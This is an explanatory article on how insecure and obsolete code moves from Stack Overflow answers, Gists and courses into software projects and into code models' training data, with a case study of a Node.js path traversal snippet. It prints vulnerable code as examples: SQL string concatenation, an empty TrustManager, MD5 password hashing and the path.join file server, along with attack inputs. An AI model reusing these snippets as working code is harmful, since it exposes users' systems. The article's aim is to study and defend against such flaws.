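# How insecure and outdated code spreads from public forums into the output of code models

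## How public code reaches a code model

Code models are language models that write computer programs. A user describes a task in ordinary words or provides a half-finished program, and the model supplies the code. Well-known products that use code models include GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Developers train these models on very large amounts of existing code, much of it public. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the code-hosting site GitHub and the question-and-answer forum Stack Overflow among the sources.

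Some public code has security flaws, and some calls functions that no longer exist. Carryover occurs when a model generates code that repeats a defect in its training corpus, the code and text it learned from. It is hard to establish how much of the insecure and outdated code that models write comes from carryover, partly because a defect can spread through several people's code before it reaches a model.

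### From a forum answer to a generated program

Suppose a programmer asks on Stack Overflow how to look up a customer by name in a database. Someone replies with a snippet, a short piece of code meant for reading or copying. The snippet works but is open to attack. Other programmers find it through a search engine and paste it into their own projects. *Ocassionally Secure* (2024) cites an analysis of 1.3 million Android apps in which 15.4% contained code from Stack Overflow. People who answer questions also sometimes take their code from existing projects, so a forum post may itself be a copy.

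Copied code loses its link to the original, so later fixes to the original don't automatically reach the copy. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary dependency, where a project imports a library by name and can get the library maintainers' fixes by updating. Whoever pasted the code has to maintain it themselves and may never learn that the original had a fault.

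Corpus builders then download public repositories in bulk, remove duplicates, screen for licences and filter out files that look useless. The Stack v2 is one openly published corpus built this way. Builders can also add forum posts directly, so a single snippet may enter a corpus both as an answer and as part of many projects. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that models memorise more of their training data when the data repeats more often, the model is larger and the prompt is longer.

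Pretraining comes next, and it uses most of the corpus. Software splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), and the model estimates at each position how probable every possible next token is, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually stands at position t. For any one context, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. To take invented figures: if 70 of 100 similar database queries continue insecurely and 30 continue safely, the best prediction is 70% and 30%. The formula has no term for security, and none for age. Real models generalise across contexts and do not keep a tally for each one, so the frequencies in their output need not match those in the corpus.

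Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Developers give the model requests paired with good answers, or have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that score well, often by passing tests. Both methods change the probabilities the model learned in pretraining, but they do not necessarily make secure code more likely. If a test only checks whether a query returns the right customer record, an insecure query that returns it earns the same reward as a safe one.

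Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user's request, the open files and any documentation that a tool fetches become the context, and the system picks one token at a time according to the model's probabilities. This usually involves chance, so the same request may yield a safe query one time and an insecure one the next. The prompt may also contain a defect, and if the output repeats it, the repetition need not come from training.

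Jahanshahi and Mockus regard the relation between training code and generated code as a new type of software supply chain, which resembles copying but hides where the code came from. The chain can also be circular, because people publish generated code and later training corpora include it.

### Four kinds of defect

"Insecure and outdated code" covers several faults that need different checks and different repairs. Some code was insecure from the day its author wrote it, like this Python version of the customer lookup:

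```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The program inserts the visitor's text directly into a command in SQL, the language used to query databases. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, which makes the command's condition true for every row, and receives the whole table. The safe form, `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, passes the name separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

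Other code became insecure while staying exactly as it was:

```python
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

MD5 turns a password into a fixed-length string, called a hash, so that a website does not have to store the password itself. Ronald Rivest designed it in 1992, and it was first declared dead in about 2005, according to the iTnews article *Author pronounces MD5 crypt dead*. Its speed is a weakness for passwords because a thief who has the hashes can quickly run guesses through MD5 until one matches.

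It is easier to tell when md5crypt became outdated. Poul-Henning Kamp built this separate and much slower scheme on MD5 in 1995. It adds random data to the password and repeats the hashing a thousand times. In June 2012, after a password breach at LinkedIn, people online were recommending md5crypt as the remedy, and Kamp (2012) posted a notice, *CVE-2012-3287*, saying he no longer considered it safe. Muffett, in *MD5crypt Password Hashing Algorithm is no longer considered safe by author*, wrote that its use for passwords "should now be considered a bug". A forum post from the 1990s that recommended md5crypt would now be an obsolete answer, though it was sound when written.

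Deprecated code is often harmless to security:

```python
df = df.append(new_rows)
```

A deprecated API is a library function that its maintainers advise against using and usually plan to remove. The maintainers of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, deprecated its `append` method in favour of `pd.concat` and removed it in version 2.0. A program that calls `append` with a newer pandas stops with an error, which inconveniences its owner but doesn't help an attacker. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on training data and generated code, therefore classes the call as a fault of correctness and compatibility. But a deprecated function can also be a security risk. Python's developers deprecated `ssl.wrap_socket` partly because it opened insecure connections.

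The last defect lies outside the program's own logic:

```groovy
implementation "org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core:2.14.1"
```

A build file can request version 2.14.1 of Log4j, a Java logging library, without containing any programming error. But that version has the flaw known as Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, which let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log specially written text. The fix is to change the version number, but nothing in a file written before that month marks the old number as unsafe.

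The American non-profit MITRE keeps two public catalogues that give these faults their standard names. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) numbers types of mistake, and CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities, so one weakness can underlie many CVEs. For example, the security company HackenProof lists CWE-917, the injection of commands through an expression language, as the weakness underlying Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228). MITRE compiled its latest annual ranking of weaknesses from 39,080 CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). That ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), places SQL injection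 (CWE-89) second and path traversal (CWE-22), in which a request reaches files outside the folder it should be limited to, sixth.

### Static analysis and dynamic tests

Common static analysis tools such as Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL check code for known bad patterns without running it. A simple rule might flag every call to `execute` whose argument is a string built with a plus sign. More elaborate rules follow a value from where a user enters it to where the program uses it. The method takes little enough computation to use on whole corpora. He et al. describe an audit that ran 686 Semgrep rules over about 4.4 million Python functions.

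Such a tool warns when it finds a pattern, whether or not anyone can exploit it. In the customer lookup, `name` might come from a fixed list inside the program that no visitor can change. A call to MD5 might compute a label for a cached file, with no password involved. MITRE (2011) similarly describes a weakness as a type of developer error considered apart from its context, and says that sometimes "it might not have any security relevance at all".

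Static tools also miss insecure code. CyberSecEval, a security benchmark for language models, uses a detector with 189 rules. In a manual check reported by He and colleagues, 96% of the detector's warnings were correct (precision), but it found only 79% of the insecure passages its rules were supposed to cover (recall).

A dynamic test runs the program on ordinary inputs to see whether it works and on hostile ones to see whether an attack succeeds. For the customer lookup, a tester could fill a database with three invented customers and submit `' OR '1'='1` as the name. If all three rows come back, the lookup is vulnerable, at least in the test's setting. A successful attack also shows that hostile input can reach the faulty line and that no earlier check stops it, which a static warning does not establish.

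Testing code by attacking it is laborious, because the code must run with all its libraries in an isolated environment, and somebody has to write an attack that suits the task. A failed attack is also poor evidence of safety, because it covers only the inputs that the tester tried. Neither an injection rule nor an ordinary functional test is likely to catch the Log4j line. A checker has to compare the version number with a list of CVEs to catch it. Similarly, finding deprecated calls requires a record of which library version removed which function.

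### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is that the same faulty pattern appears in both public and generated code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports weaknesses in the output of every model it covers, which it says suggests that models "tend to reproduce common insecure coding patterns present in their training data". The experiment measured only output, so the link to training data is an inference. The evidence is stronger when the shared pattern is distinctive. For example, *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) follows a Node.js path traversal snippet through GitHub and Stack Overflow, then finds it in 76 of 80 chatbot answers.

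Even so, a model's insecure code may resemble public code for other reasons. The insecure line may be the shortest solution to the problem, or the prompt may have suggested it. He et al. list model architecture, alignment, prompts and decoding (the procedure for picking tokens) as contributors alongside the data.

Evidence of copying requires a close text match, or a version history, that ties one piece of code to another. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018) show in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* that few matches meet that standard. They compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with 111 open-source projects, and their tools reported 2,289 similar pairs. Two investigators then read every pair and looked for its history.

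| What the investigators found | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Boilerplate that many programs share | 1,495 |
| Copied from a project to the forum | 247 |
| Not really similar | 226 |
| Copied to the forum from another source, such as Java's own code | 197 |
| Very similar, but no evidence of direction | 107 |
| Similar because both implement the same interface or extend the same class | 16 |
| Copied from the forum to a project | 1 |

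A remark in the post, such as "copied" or "borrowed", usually showed which way the code had been copied. In the only pair where code went from the forum to a project, the evidence was that the code appeared in the project one day after the answer was posted, and that the person who had asked the question was one of the project's authors. The ratio of 247 to 1 does not measure copying in general, because Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues chose projects more than two years older than their forum data in order to study copying into the forum.

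Version histories can also help identify vulnerable code in a training corpus. Jahanshahi and Mockus compute a hash of each file's contents and look it up in World of Code, an archive of the histories of most public repositories. If a project later replaced that file, and the programmer's note on the change contains words that indicate a security fix, they count the older version as vulnerable. A match shows that this exact file is in the corpus and that somebody later changed it. Whether the file is correctly counted as vulnerable depends on the accuracy of the note, and the method doesn't show whether the file affects what a model writes.

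Tracing generated code back to its source is harder still. Gurioli and colleagues distinguish exact copies, copies with renamed variables, copies with altered statements, and code that does the same job but is written differently. They built a search tool for exact and renamed copies and tested it on fragments from a collection of 100,000 snippets. The tool would score 100% if it always ranked the true source first. It scored 89.6% on fragments of 60 tokens, about six lines, and 10.5% on fragments of 7 tokens. Many insecure idioms are only a line or two long, which puts them near the bottom of that range. Gurioli and colleagues add that a match does not prove that the model memorised the source, and that this type of search is impossible when a developer keeps the training data secret.

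Researchers can test cause directly only by experiment, changing the training data and checking whether the output changes. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, trained one model on an original dataset and another on a version without detectable vulnerabilities, and the second wrote code with fewer security issues. Such a comparison is convincing to the extent that everything else stays equal, including the amount of data, which shrinks when faulty code is filtered out. Researchers can't use it to trace a particular line of output to a specific file. Results from a small model also may not hold for a large commercial one, which few outsiders could afford to train even once.

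What an experiment can show also depends on whether it changed the prompt or the training data. *SoK* (2025) describes a test with 200 vulnerable functions in which some prompts contained the faulty version and others the repaired one. Models that saw repaired code reproduced vulnerabilities no less often. Because the weights stayed the same throughout, this result is evidence about the influence of the prompt. Training data can also have a real but small effect. In one comparison that He and colleagues cite, removing syntax errors from the training data lowered the share of invalid programs from 7.13% to 6.68%.

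## Insecure and obsolete answers on Stack Overflow, and their copying into projects

Stack Overflow opened in 2008 and held about 23 million answers by September 2017. Estimates of how much of its code is insecure range from about one snippet in 730 to nearly one in three, mainly because researchers examined very different samples.

### How much insecure code the forum holds

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues studied only code that calls a security library, for instance to encrypt data or open a protected connection. They found 3,834 distinct snippets of this kind in nearly two million Android posts from a March 2016 copy of the forum. Two reviewers labelled 1,360 of them by hand, with a third to settle disputes, and judged 420 insecure. The researchers then used these labels to train a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary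 between two groups, here from the tokens in each snippet. It marked 1,161 of the 3,834 snippets as insecure.

That count is probably low for this kind of code. The reviewers accepted a snippet as secure if it broke good practice without being easy to exploit, or if it left the choice of algorithm to the reader. The classifier also missed 19 of 84 insecure snippets in the best of five test rounds, while wrongly flagging 7 of 188 secure ones.

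The insecure snippets were concentrated in a few tasks. Among the hand-labelled snippets, 277 of the 431 that dealt with TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, were insecure, as were 159 of the 189 that used symmetric encryption. None of the 279 snippets on digital signatures were insecure, largely because they only read existing signatures. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) reports a similar pattern in Java answers, where 355 of 505 posts about TLS and its predecessor SSL suggested insecure solutions. In every year, at least 41% of new security-related answers were insecure.

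Insecure practices appear much less common in ordinary code. Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019), in *Snakes in Paradise?*, searched 529,054 blocks of Python code from 44,966 answers for practices such as code injection, weak ciphers and unprotected connections. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) reports that they found at least one such practice in 3,685 blocks, or about 0.7%. One answer can contain many blocks, so the share of answers affected was higher, at 7.1%. Among accepted answers, which the asker has marked as the best, it was 9.8%.

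Jallow and Bugiel, who later repeated this work in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025), explain that the search matched only the names of functions known for unsafe use, so some of its hits may be harmless. It also covered only questions that Python files on GitHub link to, so the sample leans towards answers that people reuse.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran the static analysis tool Cppcheck on 646,716 C and C++ snippets for *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*. They discarded 129,395 warnings about syntax errors, which arise because snippets are usually fragments, and were left with 11,748 snippets that had a weakness in at least one version. They checked 100 of the warnings and agreed with 85. Cppcheck recognises only 59 of the 89 CWE types that apply to these languages, so the scan must have missed some weaknesses. The share of snippets with a weakness doubled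 between 2008 and 2018.

In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) manually reviewed 72,483 C++ snippets, each used in at least one GitHub project. They found 99 vulnerable snippets, which contained 31 types of vulnerability.

| Study | Code examined | Method | Share judged insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Android snippets that call security libraries | Trained classifier | 30% |
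| Zhang and colleagues | C and C++ snippets of at least five lines | Cppcheck | 1.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Python blocks of any kind | Search for function names | 0.7% |
| Verdi and colleagues | C++ snippets in use on GitHub | Reading by hand | 0.14% |

The risk of copying insecure code is therefore small for an arbitrary piece of Python or C++ and large for Android file encryption. The gap between the last row and the Cppcheck result is harder to explain. Cppcheck reports faults such as memory leaks whether or not anyone could exploit them, and it scanned old versions of each snippet as well as current ones. People reviewing 72,000 snippets can dismiss harmless cases, but they can also overlook real ones.

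People also share insecure code outside Stack Overflow. *Share, But Be Aware* (2019) covers 5,822 public Python Gists, small files that people publish on GitHub. About 31% had at least one "security smell", a pattern that may indicate a weakness. The smells included 689 passwords or other secrets written into the code.

### Answers that are out of date

In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched a 2017 copy of the forum for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded threads in which the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since those threads might be about an old system. The search returned 52,177 answers. Two of the researchers read a random 669 and rejected 167 as false positives, such as answers whose comments only predicted that they might become obsolete. They then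 sampled more answers until they had 669 obsolete ones to study in detail.

Of these answers, 31.7% became obsolete because of new library versions and 30.9% because of changes to a programming language. Most of the rest had dead links or described old tools. Zhang and colleagues argue against simply deleting obsolete answers because 63.8% of them still worked for people using older software, though the others no longer worked.

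Readers complained about 58.4% of the 52,177 answers within 24 hours, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half were probably already obsolete when posted. One answer recommended the C# class `SoapFormatter`. Three minutes later, a commenter wrote that the class was obsolete and that `BinaryFormatter` should replace it. Microsoft has since deprecated `BinaryFormatter` too, because it is unsafe with untrusted data.

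The 58.4% may overstate how many answers were already obsolete when posted, because it covers only answers that someone complained about, and a new answer gets attention that a nine-year-old one may not. The shares by topic are minimum figures, since they also leave out obsolete answers that drew no complaint. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, ranked highest, with complaints about 0.36% of its answers.

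Zhang and colleagues also made one check that did not depend on comments, which was to look for answers that cited replaced RFCs. RFCs are numbered documents that define internet protocols, and a new one often replaces an old one. Of the 10,793 answers that cited a replaced RFC, only 611 (5.7%) had an update that reflected the new one.

### Why bad answers persist

Readers can upvote answers they find useful. They can see at once whether code works, but usually not whether it is secure. Fischer and colleagues found nearly equal average scores for secure and insecure answers (4.8 and 4.4). In the Java study, insecure posts averaged a higher score than secure ones (14 against 5). Rahman and colleagues found no relation between the answerer's reputation and insecure code.

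Someone who notices a flaw can vote the answer down, but only once. The natural place to explain the problem is a comment below the answer, which a person copying the code may never read. Fischer and colleagues found that snippets with security warnings appeared in apps more often than snippets without them. The warnings are unlikely to have encouraged copying. Popular posts attract more readers, and so more warnings and more copying.

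Comments often don't lead to a correction. Jallow and Bugiel found security-related comments on 3.1 million posts, of which 98,139 had also received an edit whose note mentioned security. This share, about 3%, is a rough estimate because their software relies on keywords and people who edit posts don't have to leave a note. In the hand-checked sample of obsolete answers, Zhang and colleagues also found that few complaints led to a correction. Users updated only 20.5% of the answers after a complaint and added a new answer in another 6.3% of cases, taking 118 days on average.

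An answer's author may have left the site or changed fields. In a discussion that Zhang and colleagues quote, one user objected, "I don't want to have to regularly rework my answers". Stack Overflow (2019) wrote on its blog that nobody maintains snippets from years ago, "nor should they", and left it to whoever uses the code to check it. Among C and C++ snippets with weaknesses, 69% had never been revised.

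### How researchers match snippets to projects

A link to the forum in a project's source code is the best sign that its developer used an answer, but many developers leave no link. Verdi and colleagues cite a survey of 122 Stack Overflow users in which 79% had copied code from the site within the past month and about half had done so without naming the post. To find copies without links, researchers use clone-detection software, which searches for similar passages of code.

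The simplest clone detectors compare sequences of tokens and find only exact copies. Fischer and colleagues needed something more flexible, because Android apps come as compiled programs while snippets are source code. They translated both into a common form and drew a graph for each function, with instructions as points and the flow of data between them as lines. Comparing graphs directly takes too long for a million apps, so they reduced each one to a list of counts. For a snippet with counts x₁, x₂, … and an app with counts y₁, y₂, …, the similarity is

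J = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Identical lists score 1, and Fischer and colleagues required a score of at least 0.91 for a match. Suppose a snippet has five method calls, three object creations and two returns, and a function in an app has six, three and two. Counting only these instructions, the similarity is 10/11, or 0.909, just below the threshold. The function also had to contain all of the snippet's constants and its calls to security libraries. Without that rule, two short functions that do different jobs could match by chance.

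Such a match does not always mean the code was copied, because a library may require code to be written a certain way or two people may write the same short solution independently. Clone detectors also miss copies that a developer has reworked, and researchers usually exclude very short snippets, including one-line insecure idioms, because they match too much code.

It can also be hard to tell which way code was copied. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues found that code moves from projects to the forum too. Comparing dates helps, because code that was in a project before an answer was posted can't have come from that answer.

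In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues checked the dates of 102,236 passages in GitHub files that matched forum snippets. They discarded 17,694 of them, or 17%, because the project's code was older than every matching snippet. Even when the forum post came first, the code in both may have come from a third source, such as a tutorial.

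### Copies in apps and projects

Fischer and colleagues searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play and found snippets from the forum in 200,672, the source of the 15.4% that the previous section mentioned. At least one insecure snippet appeared in 196,403 apps, among them 4,243 finance apps. A single snippet accounts for most of this total. It switches off the check that an app is talking to the right server:

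```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }
```

An app normally uses a component called a TrustManager to check the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity. In the snippet, the methods that should check the certificate are empty, so the app accepts any certificate. An attacker who controls the network, for example in a café, can pose as the server and read or change what the app sends.

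Fischer and colleagues found this snippet in 180,388 apps, but that is weak evidence that developers copied it from Stack Overflow. An empty method has no instructions to compare, so in this case the researchers matched only the method names. Java prescribes those names, so any empty TrustManager counts as a match, wherever the developer found it. The count is still good evidence that many apps had switched off the check. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4%, which is a better guide to copying. The most common of them in symmetric encryption, found in 18,000 apps, used the AES cipher in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns.

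Most matches were with code in questions. For insecure TLS code, 182,659 apps matched a snippet from a question and 22,040 matched one from an answer. People often paste code they already have into a question, so a match with a question is weaker evidence of where an app's developer got the code. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully prove where the code came from. They argue that the forum is the likely source because snippets with more views appeared in more apps, although common programming tasks would also lead to both more views and more similar code.

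Verdi and colleagues investigated whether vulnerable code had moved from Stack Overflow to GitHub, as Ashkan Sami told Stack Overflow (2019). They traced their 99 vulnerable C++ snippets to 2,859 GitHub projects. According to Jallow and Bugiel's review, they identified reuse from links that developers had left in their code. These links make it much clearer than in the app study that the code moved from Stack Overflow into the projects, rather than the reverse. However, a link does not show that the developer copied the faulty lines unchanged, and the method misses developers who copied code without linking to the post.

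A 2016 laboratory experiment by Yasemin Acar and colleagues, summarised by Jallow and colleagues, tested whether using the forum makes developers write worse code, which none of these searches can show. The researchers asked 54 developers to implement security features and gave them different sources to consult. Those who used books or official documentation were more likely to write secure code, while those who used Stack Overflow wrote code that more often worked but was less secure. The experiment is the best evidence that the source matters, because the researchers controlled which sources people had. However, it covered a small group doing set tasks and did not follow the code into real projects.

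### Projects that keep old versions

Jallow and colleagues asked what happens when someone corrects an answer after others have copied it. They took 1.5 million snippets in Java, JavaScript, Python and C that had at least ten lines and at least one edit, and compared every version with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. Matching passages resembled more than three snippets on average, so they chose one by giving priority to any post that the file linked to, then to closer matches, answers over questions, and posts with higher scores. They tested these rules on 315 passages whose files named their source, with that information hidden, and identified a named post in 304 cases.

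One study found reused snippets in 2,824 projects. In 2,109 of these, at least one snippet had changed on the forum since the developer copied it. The study found no project that had adopted a later version.

Most of these outdated copies were harmless, since people edit answers to tidy the layout or add an explanation as well as to fix faults. Jallow and colleagues searched the comments and edit notes for words that suggest a security problem, then read the results. They confirmed 26 posts whose fixes for vulnerabilities or other bugs were missing from 43 projects, about 2% of the projects with outdated code. In 38 of the 43, the fault was a weakness with a CWE number.

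Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search system, was one of the 43. In January 2012 a developer added code that matches a version of an answer first posted in 2009. The code processes XML, a text format for structured data, in a way that lets an attacker use a malicious file to make the server disclose confidential data or send requests on the attacker's behalf. A commenter pointed out the flaw almost a decade after that version appeared, and the answer was fixed in March 2021. Lucene-Solr still had the old version when Jallow and colleagues checked.

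The order of events has been reconstructed for 29 cases in which a developer copied Stack Overflow code that someone warned about. In 17, the developer copied the code before anyone had posted a warning, which came an average of 1,060 days later. In the other 12, a warning had already been on the page for an average of 495 days. Better warnings at the moment of copying could have helped only in those 12 cases.

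The figure of 43 projects is a lower bound. The search could find only vulnerabilities that someone on the forum had noticed and reported. It also left out snippets that had never changed, which include most of the weak C and C++ snippets. Other GitHub users had forked the 43 projects (copied the whole repository) an average of 1,085 times each.

### Earlier findings on newer forum data

Stack Overflow keeps changing, so a count made in 2018 may no longer hold. Jallow and Bugiel found 42 studies of security or faults in Stack Overflow code and repeated or re-examined six. They judged that four of the six would now produce significantly different results.

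Hong, Woo and Lee built Dicos, a tool that uses the edit history of Stack Overflow posts to find insecure code snippets. It flags a post if it finds at least two kinds of change between the first and last versions. These kinds include changes to security-sensitive functions and the appearance of security-related words.

| Finding | Original | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| C/C++ snippets with a weakness | 11,748 | 30,254 |
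| Share of these that nobody had revised | 69% | 80.6% |
| C/C++ contributors who had posted a weakness | 7.5% | 17.0% |
| Python questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Accepted Python answers with insecure code | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Share of Dicos's warnings that were correct | 91% | 11% |

Not all of these shifts come from changes on the forum. In the C/C++ case, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of Cppcheck and dropped the program that had identified each snippet's language, because the old version was no longer available. Both changes could affect the count. Two of the original conclusions still held: more than nine in ten snippets with weaknesses had them from the first version, and most had not changed since.

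The fall in Dicos's accuracy is even less certain. Its published program contained bugs, which Jallow and Bugiel fixed. When they ran it on the same version of the forum data that Hong and colleagues had used, it flagged 26,550 posts instead of the original 12,458. They attribute the fall in accuracy to changes in the forum, but a difference between the published program and the one used for the original paper could explain much of it.

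The Python comparison is sounder because the original program reproduced the original numbers on the old data. Whether Python answers became safer depends on the measure. The share of questions with an insecure answer fell by almost three quarters, but the number of code blocks with possible code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734, even though the newer sample contained fewer than half as many blocks. High-reputation users were still just as likely as others to post insecure code.

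Fischer and colleagues' results on Android and Java encryption were the most stable. Jallow and Bugiel could not rebuild the original classifier, so they followed the snippets that already had labels. Of the 2,370 they could trace from the 2016 data, edits had turned only nine from insecure to secure by September 2023. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people have the expertise to spot and correct such mistakes. Without the classifier, they could not measure whether newer answers are more secure.

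### Warnings, edits and nudges

Verdi and colleagues built a browser extension that warns people when they view a vulnerable snippet on Stack Overflow. According to the security company Sophos, the extension compares code with the team's database and suggests similar safe snippets from other posts. It can recognise only vulnerabilities already in the database, and it doesn't help with code that someone copied earlier.

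*Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* (2019), a follow-up by Felix Fischer and others, took the idea further for cryptography by proposing security nudges, changes to the page that steer people towards a better choice without removing the others. A classifier looks for misuse of encryption functions, and the page shows a warning beside the insecure snippet. As Jallow and colleagues describe the system, the developer can still copy the code or open a list of recommended posts that do the same job securely. These posts give developers a way to complete their task, which a plain warning doesn't. The system doesn't help when people discover the flaw only after the code has been copied, as in 17 of the 29 cases above.

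Correcting the answer itself protects later readers. When Zhang and colleagues proposed revisions to C and C++ answers with weaknesses, the community adopted 62.5% of them. This suggests that many flaws remain because nobody offers a fix rather than because users object to one. The approach is hard to automate. Jallow and Bugiel decided against commenting on all the weak snippets they had found, because a warning without a specific explanation and fix would be of little use. Some snippets are insecure on purpose, for example when the question asks how an attack works.

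Fixing code that has already been copied requires notifying the projects' maintainers, whose responses vary widely. Verdi and colleagues contacted the owners of 117 affected projects, according to Sophos. Only 15 replied, and several of those refused to make a change or played down the risk. By contrast, when Jallow and colleagues contacted 43 projects, the maintainers of 33 supplied a fix. Jallow and colleagues had chosen popular, active projects and could point to a specific correction on the forum for each one.

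Jallow and colleagues propose automating this last step. Tools such as Dependabot already notify developers when a library they import has a new version. A similar tool could notify them when someone adds a security warning or a fix to a post they copied code from. Jallow and colleagues knew of no tool that did this for forum snippets. It would need a record of which post the code came from, but only 13 of the 43 projects that missed a fix contained a link to the post.

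## One vulnerable Node.js snippet followed from 2010 to chatbots

In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Jafar Akhoundali, a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, and three colleagues trace one vulnerable Node.js pattern from a 2010 post through forums and courses to 1,756 GitHub projects, then test whether chatbots write it too. Most studies of insecure snippets cover one stage of their spread, and this is the most complete trace of a single pattern so far. The researchers also tried to get the projects repaired, mostly without success.

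### How the file server leaks files

The pattern is a static file server, a program that sends files from a folder to anyone who requests them over the web. Programmers use one to put up a simple website or to preview pages on their own computer. In Node.js it takes only a few lines:

```js
http.createServer((request, response) => {
  const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
  const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
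  response.end(fs.readFileSync(filename));
}).listen(8080);
```

The first line creates a server and gives it a function to run for every request. The second extracts the path from the requested address, so a request for `http://localhost:8080/cats/tom.jpg` yields `/cats/tom.jpg`. The third appends this path to the folder the server is running in, which `process.cwd()` returns. If that folder is `/home/myapp`, the result is `/home/myapp/cats/tom.jpg`. The fourth line reads the file and sends its contents, and the last makes the server listen on port 8080.

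The flaw is in the third line. In a file path, `..` means the folder one level up. `path.join` puts its two arguments together and then resolves every `..` to get a shorter path that leads to the same place. If a visitor requests `/../../etc/passwd`, the steps are:

```
/home/myapp  +  /../../etc/passwd
/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd
/etc/passwd
```

The first `..` cancels `myapp` and the second cancels `home`. The server then sends the visitor `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix-like system. An attacker doesn't need to know how deep the public folder is, because `path.join` ignores any `..` left over once it reaches the root directory. The same method exposes `/proc/self/environ`, which holds the server's environment variables, where many programs keep passwords and access keys.

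The fourth line adds another problem by loading the whole file into memory before sending anything. An attacker can request `/dev/urandom`, a special file that supplies endless random data, and the server runs out of memory and crashes.

After joining the paths, a safe server checks that the result is still inside the public folder. `path.join` can't make this check because it only rearranges text, and nothing in its arguments marks the first folder as a boundary.

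### Fifteen years of copies and disputed warnings

The oldest copy the researchers found is *Node.JS static file web server*, a 2010 Gist by the user ryanflorence. Few Gists get as much attention as this one. It has 204 forks and 543 stars, which GitHub users give to things they like or want to find again.

In 2012, a commenter warned that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but a third developer tested the code and declared it safe. In June 2018, someone described the attack, a request for `/../../../etc/shadow`, the file where Unix-like systems keep password hashes. In March 2020, someone replied, "I guess you're not familiar with how path.join works", believing that the function could not produce a path outside the server's folder.

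Commenters on the Gist focused much more on an outdated function call. The code calls `path.exists`, which Node's developers had moved to `fs.exists` (later deprecated too), so it stopped with an error on newer versions. In 2015, one reader asked the author to "fix for future generations". In 2016, another posted what he called a fixed version of the whole code, which used the new function name but kept the path traversal flaw. The outdated call got attention because it broke the program for anyone running it on a newer version, while the security flaw had no visible effect.

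The pattern spread to better-known places. A community-written document for Mozilla developers included it in 2015, and nobody fixed it there until 2022. It reached Stack Overflow in late 2015, in an answer to a question with more than 758,000 views. Users updated the answer several times without removing the flaw. In 2016 it appeared under a second question, which has over 88,000 views. One developer there suspected a vulnerability but could not confirm it, so readers took the code to be safe.

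Teachers also used the pattern. Akhoundali and colleagues found it in several Node.js courses, and other teaching material has the same fault. Bevry's *advanced servers*, a lesson from an online course, joins a folder to the requested path without checking it, and the example server in course notes in a Caltech code repository does the same with the requested address.

Correct advice existed alongside these examples. *Securing against filesystem hacking exploits*, a section of Packt's *Node Cookbook*, has readers build a deliberately insecure file server to learn about such mistakes. Copes's *Servers and environment* tells students that just joining a public folder to the requested path can let visitors reach files outside that folder. A programmer who found one of the popular copies first had no reason to look for either source.

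One small branch of the family shows how a correction can miss earlier copies. A developer named Mejia posted his own rewrite under the 2010 Gist. The code in the current version of his tutorial, *Building a Node js static file server files over HTTP using ES6*, strips any leading `..` from the request and has a comment explaining the attack. In 2019 the user kevin-bruton saved a server on GitHub that closely resembles Mejia's, down to the comments, but doesn't sanitize the requested path. It is probably a copy of an earlier version of Mejia's code.

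The dates of the vulnerable files on GitHub roughly fit this history. The number of files grew each year until about 2017, shortly after the Mozilla and Stack Overflow copies appeared, and grew again from 2019, when a popular free Node.js course came out. Akhoundali and colleagues say they would need more evidence to blame the course, and note that the number of developers was rising anyway.

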